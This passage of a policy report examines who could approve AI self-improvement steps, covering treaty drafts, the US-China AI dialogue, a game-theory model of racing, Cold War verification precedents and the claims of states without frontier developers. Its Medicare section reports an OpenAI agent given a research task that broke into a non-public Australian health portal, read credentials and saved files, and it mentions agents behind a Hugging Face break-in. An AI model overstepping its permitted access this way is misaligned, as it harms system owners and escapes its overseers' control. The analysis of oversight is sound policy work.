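This reply works for an approver that only gives or refuses permission. It is much weaker for a single laboratory, whose managers would have the most capable AI and no competitor able to resist them. Governments also dislike handing over such technology, as the United States found when it proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan. The framework convention's council, agency and court would offer some protection, but only if they could stop the laboratory without its cooperation. Chips that can be disabled remotely might let them do this. MIRI's draft lists chips that its Executive Council could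 disable this way among the possible methods of checking compliance, though engineers would still have to make them secure.

### Which proposals have official support

No government appears to have endorsed MIRI's draft or a multinational laboratory with exclusive rights. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

ControlAI has more political contacts. According to its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), it has presented its work to government bodies, and Miotti counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who warn of extinction from superintelligence and want binding limits, up to a ban. These are individual lawmakers, and their support for restricting superintelligence does not commit them to the institutions in *A Narrow Path*. Miotti himself saw "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation" in June.

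OpenAI's standards are only a company's proposal, but they would require the least from governments because the safety institutes already exist. Their weak point is CAISI, which would have to lead the work with a small budget and no permanent head.

The United Nations already has an official forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests that the Dialogue work with the UN's scientific panel on AI to produce a common framework for testing frontier models. Even if governments accepted the suggestion, each country would still decide what to do about a model that failed the tests.

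## The United States and China: why a rival's approval is distrusted

As long as each country decides for itself what to do about a dangerous AI system, the United States and China each have to guess how carefully the other is deciding. Suppose an official in Beijing learns that two executives at an American company have approved a self-improvement step. She has not seen their evidence and does not know whether anyone objected or whether the executives seriously considered refusing. An official in Washington would have the same problem with an approval inside a Chinese laboratory.

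To an outsider, a careful approval looks much like a formality, because both end with a signature and a training run. This can quickly destroy trust. In an example with invented numbers, a rival thinks a laboratory is equally likely to be careful, refusing half of the steps it considers, or careless, refusing none. The rival then learns that the laboratory has approved all three steps it has considered. A careful laboratory would do that one time in eight and a careless one every time, so the chance that this one is careful falls from a half to a ninth. The laboratory may still be careful, if all three steps were safe.

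A rival would find refusals more convincing than approvals, but refusals are harder to see because they don't eventually produce a model that other people can test. OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but a foreign government could suspect that the company was still using the model in its own research, and would need access to the company to find out.

### What the two governments have agreed

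The two governments held what China calls their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but no second round followed. Attaching the new dialogue to the trade talks gives it senior leaders and a regular schedule, but it also means that a dispute over tariffs or chips could easily interrupt it.

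On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the talks would continue and that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the talks. Washington uses "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and Beijing uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but China's announcements kept "AI".

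Differing definitions of "SI" are harmless while the United States and China are only talking, but they could matter in a treaty. A promise to restrict "SI" could cover every chatbot if the term is used in Trump's broad sense, or nothing that exists if it is used in the sense of scientists who want a ban on superintelligence.

Bessent described the purpose of the next round on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

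Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its summary of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. As with the Beijing rule, each side will supply the required human, and neither can check what the other's human does.

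The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by 1 December, so it is unclear whether the round took place.

It is also unclear whether self-improvement was on the agenda. The public descriptions mention risks and benefits, incidents, testing and human control but not self-improvement, though officials could have raised it under any of these topics. The emphasis on testing before release suggests that the governments were thinking about products. An outside proposal for the next round, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), also goes no further than suggesting that the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

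### What an incident channel can do

An incident channel is a form of notification that comes only after something has gone wrong. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several experts' views on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need laws requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack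 that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would also include accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research, the category closest to self-improvement.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows why the reporting laws have to come first. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Even with a hotline to Beijing, Washington could not have told China who was to blame before the public knew about the attack, because it could only pass on what OpenAI had discovered.

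The channel could still help prepare for a later agreement, because officials would learn whom to call and each side would see whether the other's reports turned out to be true. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support, but that talking could help both governments understand the risks.

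### Who should govern frontier AI, according to each government

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI and that his government would not let it happen, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council much the same thing a year earlier.

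Yet Trump also said he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, which cites Fox News. The two statements are consistent if he means that each country should write its own rules. But he has also resisted binding rules at home, and before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

China presents itself as a supporter of international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 backed an AI body within the United Nations and called for equal rights for all states, whatever their size or political system. It also criticised countries that form exclusive groups to hold back others' AI, presumably aiming at American chip export controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai.

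China's proposals are mainly about sharing the benefits of AI, coordinating standards and giving poorer countries a voice. Beijing does not appear to have offered any international body, including its own, the power to block a self-improvement step by a Chinese developer, and China's domestic rules do not clearly require approval for one either. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but he again did not say who should approve such steps.

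Although the two governments disagree about international organisations, in practice they agree that no outsider should approve their own companies' work. Both also have a strong interest in leading in AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 20 November Bessent called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. Four days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

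American developers share the concern. In an essay describing two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules. In the third step of his September plan, Amodei asks democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

The danger is that one government promises to slow down but secretly continues. The other could then be worse off than with no agreement, because it would give up its lead while believing this was safe.

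Embedded evaluators might reassure American companies about each other. Beijing has much less reason to trust METR, an American evaluator that Anthropic chose, and Washington would hardly trust a Chinese evaluator that a Chinese laboratory had chosen.

### Conitzer's game

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) offers a simple model of how much it matters whether one side can trust the other. Vincent Conitzer is a computer scientist who works on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. His model has two players, which could be companies or countries, and each decides whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI).

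A player that starts RSI gains a benefit of 1, and the other player gains nothing from it. Each RSI process also does expected damage *r* to each player. If both start, the damage might add up, so that each suffers 2*r*. Or the two risks might overlap completely, for example if RSI either always ends in disaster or never does. A second process then adds no risk, and each player suffers only *r*.

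The table gives one player's result. The game is symmetrical, so the rival's results follow the same pattern.

| Your choice | Rival starts, risks add up | Rival starts, risks overlap | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* |
| Refrain | −*r* | −*r* | 0 |

When the risks add up, starting changes your own result by 1 − *r* whatever the rival does. Conitzer works through three values:

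- At *r* = 1/4, both players start, and both end up better off than if neither had.
- At *r* = 3/4, both still start, but each ends up at −1/2, when they could have had 0 by refraining. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the same result holds for any *r* between 1/2 and 1.
- At *r* = 3/2, neither starts, because RSI would hurt the player that started it.

Trust helps little in any of these cases. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player certain that its rival would refrain could still gain 1/4 by starting. An agreement would therefore need a penalty greater than 1/4, or greater than 1/2 if a violator had an even chance of being caught.

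Trust becomes decisive when the risks overlap and *r* is more than 1. At *r* = 3/2, a player whose rival starts gets −1/2 by also starting and −3/2 by refraining, so it should start. If the rival refrains, the player gets −1/2 by starting and 0 by refraining, so it should refrain. Both starting and both refraining are therefore stable outcomes. Conitzer compares this to two people who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles anyway, the other can't save the house by holding back and may as well light some too. But it would be crazy for both to light candles when both could leave them unlit.

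His tables also show how much trust is enough. Suppose you think the rival will refrain with probability *p*. Starting gives you 1 − *r* either way. Refraining costs you *r* only if the rival starts, so it gives −(1 − *p*)*r*. Refraining is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{1}{r}$$

A country needs to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival will refuse when *r* = 3/2, but only one-third confident when *r* = 3, because joining in makes less sense as the danger grows.

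Conitzer's model leaves out the loss from being the only one without the new technology, which both governments care about. If that loss is 1, the same size as the benefit, then at *r* = 3/2 a government would need to be more than 80% confident. A rival's internal approval process that outsiders cannot see is unlikely to inspire that much confidence, even if the people running it are conscientious.

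The two governments may not be playing this version of the game. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, which suggests he would put *r* well below 1. A president who believed that would start even if he trusted China completely. The dialogue might then be more useful for showing each side how serious the risks are than for building trust. Conitzer thinks most people he met at an AI safety event in October would put *r* far above 3/2, and argues that nobody understands the risks well enough to say RSI is safe.

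The model also assumes that both players are equally exposed and that each chooses once, whereas real governments would choose repeatedly and could react to each other. Conitzer acknowledges that there may be no single button to press, but notes that people could create a sharp decision by defining a clear red line. Without one, a rival's "refusal" might mean anything from stopping all AI-led research to postponing one training run.

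### Two tests from the Cold War

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is an example of one side asking for a great deal of assurance. The United States had the only atomic bombs, and its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an International Atomic Development Authority own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work, and license and inspect the rest. No government could use its UN Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

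Five days later the Soviet Union's Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, then settle the controls. The Soviet government objected to broad foreign inspection and would not give up its veto, because it expected the Americans and their allies to hold a majority in the new authority. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach in December by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. Stalin was already building his own bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1949, and he might have refused any plan.

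Any strict agreement on AI self-improvement would raise the same three disputes. China would have to open its laboratories to foreigners, both countries would have to accept a body that could overrule them, and one of them would have to go first. If Washington insisted on keeping its lead until Chinese compliance was beyond doubt, Beijing could reasonably see the agreement as a way to make its second place permanent. One condition is better than in 1946, because both countries have capable developers and so have something to give up.

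The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, required very little assurance that states were complying. It came into force in 1975 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It gave inspectors no right to visit suspected sites. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and was one of the three states that kept its official copies, but it still ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work was done through Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia did not admit the truth until 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin, 17 years after the convention took effect.

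A rule requiring the state's approval would not have helped, because the Soviet state had approved the work. Any AI agreement in which each government only certifies that its own regulator has examined a step has the same problem, because a step could break the agreement even if the certificate were genuine.

Many Soviet officials made the opposite mistake and did not believe that the United States had ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he had assumed the American programme was continuing until he visited American sites in December 1991 and found no evidence of it. In Conitzer's terms, *p* stayed low for 22 years although the United States really was refraining.

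### Approvals that a rival might accept

If neither side will trust the other's word, it has to see something. Four arrangements would let it see different amounts.

Under a mutual notice agreement, each government would tell the other before one of its developers took a self-improvement step above an agreed size. Despite their distrust, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, and Russia later took on the Soviet commitment. An AI notice might include the date, the approximate computing power, how much of the research AI agents would lead, and who approved the step. It would reveal the developer's schedule, which competitors would like to know, but not its methods.

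Notice could not show that an approval was careful, but it would make secret steps riskier, because any large undeclared run that later came to light would be a clear breach. The governments could also announce refusals, which would do them little harm and give a rival some reason to raise its estimate of *p*. But as Triolo pointed out about incidents, a government can pass on only what its companies have to report, and no American federal law currently makes them report a planned step. A rival will therefore find it hardest to trust an approval that stays inside a company, since even the home government may not know about it.

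In a joint review, experts from both countries would examine the evidence for a self-improvement step, or for a group of similar steps, and record where they agreed and disagreed. Chinese officials took part in a similar review of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification. For AI, each side would have to show its test results, safeguards, past incidents and reasons for thinking that the monitoring would work. It might be able to withhold the training method. But Anthropic has already redacted much of METR's evidence, and it would be even less willing to show such evidence to a foreign government.

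The reviewers would also need to agree on what makes an approval acceptable. In October, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for proceeding with RSI. Its members were mostly worried about the same thing, but their conditions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure that AI would not send out probes and take over most of the universe. Conitzer thinks they differed because they had different ideas of what RSI would lead to. Officials from Washington and Beijing would start further apart because, unlike the group's members, they would have national interests to defend.

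Under a system of foreign observers, each side would place its own people inside the other's laboratories. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. They could learn a lot at the gate because missiles had to leave through it. AI self-improvement produces nothing to count at a gate, so an observer would need to be in the building and probably in the meetings. She would then learn what an unreleased model could do, which engineers had objected, and which security flaws the company had not yet fixed.

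It seems unlikely that either government will soon agree to let the other's observers into its laboratories. American investigators are already looking into possible chip smuggling, and an American observer in a Chinese laboratory would also fall under suspicion. Observers could start more easily with safety research that both sides wanted to share.

**A neutral body** of experts from other countries would inspect each side's files and tell the rival only whether the step met an agreed standard. Of the four options, this would reveal the most to the body and the least to the rival, so it would best protect each side's secrets, provided that neither side's spies infiltrated the body. It would also come closest to real approval if the body could withhold its finding and the host state had promised to wait for one.

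Neither side would see the other's existing proposal as neutral. The World AI Cooperation Organization is China's project, and OpenAI's proposed network of safety institutes would have American leadership and no Chinese member. A new body would need staff who understood frontier AI and had never worked for either side, and few such people exist. Trump's objection to "globalist regulation" would also apply directly to a new body.

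| Arrangement | What each side would have to reveal | Who would see it | Could the step still go ahead over an objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual notice | Date, size and approver of a step | The rival government | Yes |
| Joint review | Test results, safeguards and past incidents | The rival's experts | Yes, unless the governments agreed otherwise |
| Foreign observers | Internal debates and unreleased models | The rival's staff, day to day | Yes, unless the governments agreed otherwise |
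| Neutral body | Nearly everything about the step | The body, with a short finding for the rival | Not if the host state had promised to wait |

Giving the rival a veto, as MIRI's draft treaty does, would solve the problem of trust but create a conflict of interest. A weaker version would let either country proceed despite the other's written objection, after which the objector could drop its own limits. Each would have a reason to take objections seriously, because in Conitzer's overlapping game a race is worse for both than mutual restraint. But a government that wanted to race could object to something trivial, then use the other's decision to proceed as an excuse to drop its own limits.

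All four arrangements would probably exclude military and intelligence projects, since neither government is likely to show those to the other. A developer could then, with its government's help, move its most dangerous step into a classified programme and stop reporting it. The Soviet Union hid a weapons programme inside a civilian organisation. Hiding a company's AI work inside a classified programme might be easier, because its model and staff can be moved without building a new factory.

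## States without frontier developers: what say they have

The United States and China can bargain over AI because each could offer to slow its own developers. Most countries are third states, which host no frontier developers and so cannot make that offer, but would share the harm if a self-improvement step went wrong. In 2026 Australia learned how little such a state may know about a foreign laboratory.

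### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had given the agent, which ran on an unreleased model, the harmless task of researching public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria. When it could not get the figures, it ran commands on the government's system, read internal files and credentials, and saved files there, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

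The government heard about this 12 weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives most of the dates:

- **18 June:** The agent enters the portal.
- **August:** OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face.
- **Early September:** Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, meets Sam Altman. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI did not formally notify the government until a week later.
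- **10 September:** OpenAI sends an email to a publicly available address.
- **23 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reveals the breach in New York, during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly.
- **6 October:** Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appears before a parliamentary committee in Sydney.

Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts better before contacting anyone. He agreed that Australia "might not have" discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that for now they decide for themselves whether to report, according to CNA's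 *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

This was not self-improvement, and the damage seems to have been small. But a self-improvement step would be even harder for Australia to notice. The agent left traces on an Australian server, where a better security team might have found them, while a training run in California leaves no traces in Australia.

The Australian government reacted fairly quickly. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and promised mandatory incident reports, an AI regulator and possible changes to criminal law, with a bill to follow in 2027. But the review's recommendation on reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), says only that the government should "consider" a mandatory scheme. Even a strict Australian law could not easily stop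 research that stays abroad, and the EU's AI Act has the same limit.

### What international law lets a neighbour demand

Australia would have some support in international law if it asked the United States to consult it about dangerous AI research. The oldest basis is a duty to warn. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. This duty is limited because a government can warn only about dangers it knows of.

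Later pollution cases went further. The Court's 2010 ruling on the pulp mill in Uruguay required states to supervise private companies and also made two findings about what a state owes its neighbours.

The Court held that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project if the project may cause significant harm across a border. It left each state to decide what the assessment should contain, so a weak assessment might still comply.

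The Court also held that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform Argentina and negotiate. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to notify a joint commission of its plans, but Uruguay authorized two mills before doing so. Uruguay had to wait while the treaty's procedure was running, but it could build without Argentina's agreement once the negotiation period had ended. The Court did not find that the finished mill had polluted the river unlawfully, and it refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill. Argentina received a declaration that Uruguay had broken the procedure.

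In 2015, in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice described a similar sequence in general international law. If an assessment confirms a risk of significant harm to another state, the state planning the work must notify that state and consult it in good faith where this is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm.

None of this amounts to a veto. An arbitral tribunal rejected one in 1957, in a dispute over Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees. France wanted to divert water from the lake for a hydroelectric scheme and return the same amount before the river reached Spain. Spain claimed that France needed its agreement. The tribunal found no general rule of international law requiring such agreement, and said that one would let a state paralyse another's authority over its own territory.

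The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles would require state authorization for hazardous activities and set out the host state's duties to other states that might be harmed. They count "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as a risk, which is how many people see full RSI. The host state would have to notify the states likely to be harmed, wait up to six months for a reply before deciding, and consult them if they asked. If the talks failed, it could go ahead but would have to take their interests into account. It could withhold industrial secrets as long as it tried in good faith to share what it could. A government invoking the draft would first have to argue that it covers software.

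In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change, which the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The judges agreed unanimously that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm extends to the climate. They treated risk assessment, notice and consultation as part of the care that states must take. They also held that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters, and that it is no defence that many other states contributed to the harm.

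The International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change helps states without frontier developers because it extends the duty to prevent environmental harm beyond shared rivers and borders. Every state has an interest in the climate, so any state may complain when another breaks the rules. A government could argue that the same applies to catastrophic AI risk. But the Court was writing about the environment, where it could rely on decades of measurements and broad scientific agreement, and it would have neither for AI self-improvement.

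Taking the argument to court would also be difficult. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Third states could instead ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on AI, as Vanuatu did on climate change. Neither country has a veto there, but the opinion would not bind them.

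### What these governments have asked for

At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The speakers wanted quite different things.

On 21 September Norway and Finland launched the text most relevant to an approval rule, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland. The president of the European Commission signed it, as did leaders or ministers from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not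 sign, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*.

The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols that include independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

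Norway and Finland have proposed an international body to oversee AI development, which Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency inspects nuclear material and reports violations, but governments license their own reactors. States convened after a developer has crossed the threshold would only be consulted. Mandatory testing before deployment would also miss a model that stays inside the company.

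The signatories have not yet answered most of the six questions for this institution. They do not say who would run it, what evidence it would see or who could review its findings, and they give it no power to refuse a step. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that they also set no thresholds, so it is unclear what would trigger a meeting.

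Two days later France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued the subject belongs before the Council because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get. The Council is the only UN body that can impose binding duties on every member, so in theory it could require consent for a self-improvement step. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

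The UN's other two forums include everyone but decide little. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments a common source of evidence. On the day of the Norwegian and Finnish launch, it argued in a brief that traditional safeguards were not keeping up with AI agents. The panel recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, including limits on agents' tools and a way to cut them off. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

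The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first meeting had never taken part in an AI debate before, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Taking part is a gain for those countries, but the Dialogue ends in a summary by its co-chairs, and developers do not have to wait for its outcome.

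On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which by his count has the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Developers that sign promise to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. On 23 November Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, called for a common framework on AI risk at the close of a summit in Bridgetown. Guterres wants one within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wants compatible national approaches rather than a single worldwide one.

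| Text, 2026 | Who backs it | Closest it comes to giving other states a say |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Leaders from 20 countries and the Commission's president | An institution that would convene states once a model crosses a threshold |
| Open letter on containment, October | About 400 scientists from 34 countries | An international body that would set containment standards and keep a register of incidents |
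| Paris Call, November | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders | Independent evaluations, with some results in a public directory |
| Bridgetown Call, November | The UN and Barbados, as hosts | Talks on a common framework |

None of these texts includes a request for a right to consent. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, went further in one respect by calling for a UN convention on AI, which would be binding law, but he did not propose that members approve each other's research. Mottley told the General Assembly that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". That is a claim to a role in writing the rules, which a government could have without any say over a particular training run.

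Some governments without leading developers do not want AI development slowed. In *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026), Jahangir and Hendrix quote Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate preemptively. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took the calls to slow down seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". States without frontier developers would therefore not necessarily vote together to refuse authorization.

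### The case for a voice, and how far it goes

The argument from shared risk starts with the ordinary moral idea that nobody should impose a serious danger on other people without giving them a say. In the opening section's invented example, the developer and its government take the gains, while most of the expected harm falls elsewhere. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah argues in the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, that governments and companies racing for advantage are "asking the wider world to bear the collective risks".

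Countries without frontier developers have a stronger claim to a say over self-improvement than over most dangers from abroad, for two further reasons. They cannot protect themselves at the border, as countries did when they grounded the 737 MAX. They may also be unable to get compensation afterwards, because a loss of control could destroy the company, the courts or the country itself. A country that wants a say therefore needs it before the developer goes ahead.

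One objection to giving these states a say is that states endanger each other all the time. Coal plants, dense farms that breed new strains of flu, and careless banks can all harm people abroad. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if everyone a decision might affect deserves a vote on it, nearly everyone in the world deserves a vote on nearly everything. Governments do not grant such votes even on nuclear power. Austria objected for years to the Czech reactors at Temelín, about 50 kilometres from its border, and obtained information and safety commitments but no right to switch them off.

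A threshold could answer part of this objection. States might reserve special rights for the very few activities that could kill millions of people in countries with no defence against them. But someone has to decide whether a given step qualifies, and people disagree about the dangers of self-improvement far more than about those of reactors. Third states would say that this uncertainty is itself a reason to consult them, while the host state would say that they are asking for power over its industry on the basis of a guess.

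A veto for every state would also fail in practice. If each of the 193 UN members independently had just a 1% chance of refusing a request, only about one request in seven would pass. A government might also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as to get a loan or a trade concession.

The objection about delay is harder to answer, because delay would hurt poorer states as well as American shareholders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a self-improvement step would lead to medicines that save 5,000 lives a year in a country of 10 million people, but has a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster that would kill a tenth of the population. Waiting a year for better safeguards would halve that chance. The wait would prevent 1,000 disaster deaths on average, but 5,000 people would die without the medicines, so the country's government should want the developer to go ahead. It should prefer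 to wait only if the original chance of disaster was above 1%.

This calculation assumes that the medicines would reach the country promptly, which a poor state has good reason to doubt. It also leaves out future generations, whom a permanent disaster would harm. A refusal would not take away the AI that people already use, and much of what governments asked for in New York and Bridgetown, such as computing power, training and models that work in African languages, does not require full RSI.

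The argument mainly supports a right for third states to be heard before the decision and to receive an answer to their objections. It gives much weaker support for letting any one of them stop the work. A body that includes some of their representatives could reasonably hold the power to refuse authorization, if the host states agreed to create one.

### Between notice and a veto

A right to be notified would be the easiest to grant, and governments have agreed on one quickly before. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Other countries began to find out two days later, when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation. By September governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others immediately of a nuclear accident that could affect them. A similar rule for AI incidents would have covered the Medicare breach, provided that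 the host state required its companies to report to it. OpenAI can evidently notify governments faster when it decides to. Kwon said it had alerted New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

Notice of a self-improvement step would have to come before the step is taken. A short summary could go to a small UN office, which would alert governments when a run passed an agreed size. That would expose less to rivals than sending the full file to all 193 UN member states.

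With a right to object, any state could file its reasons in writing, and the host state's regulator would have to reply before it approved the step. The six months allowed in the International Law Commission's draft would be far too long, since a company can train several models in that time. But foreign governments could object during the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants developers to wait, which would add no delay unless the regulator found an objection convincing.

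Many governments could not use such a right alone. High-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI and cyber incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to figures a UN official presented before the Bridgetown summit, as reported in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. Regional representatives with a shared expert staff would make more sense. The fund that helps poorer countries comply with the ozone treaty already works in a similar way, and its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones. Representatives can be pressured, though. Environmental groups have long accused Japan of using aid to win small states' votes on whaling, which Japan denies.

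States without frontier developers could also set conditions for access to their markets. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to get market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Mottley wants buyers to have an off switch for the AI they purchase. With one, Barbados could switch off a product it had bought, but not an unreleased model in San Francisco. Europe's market is large enough for its conditions to influence a developer, but Barbados would need to act with many other states to have that influence.

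Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) suggest that mid-sized economies could also gain influence by pooling computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models together. In their view, countries that only buy foreign frontier AI become dependent on the states that control it, and countries that refuse to buy it risk falling irreversibly behind. Members of such a partnership would have a real say over one developer. But they would also add another competitor to the race, and its risks would extend to countries outside the partnership.

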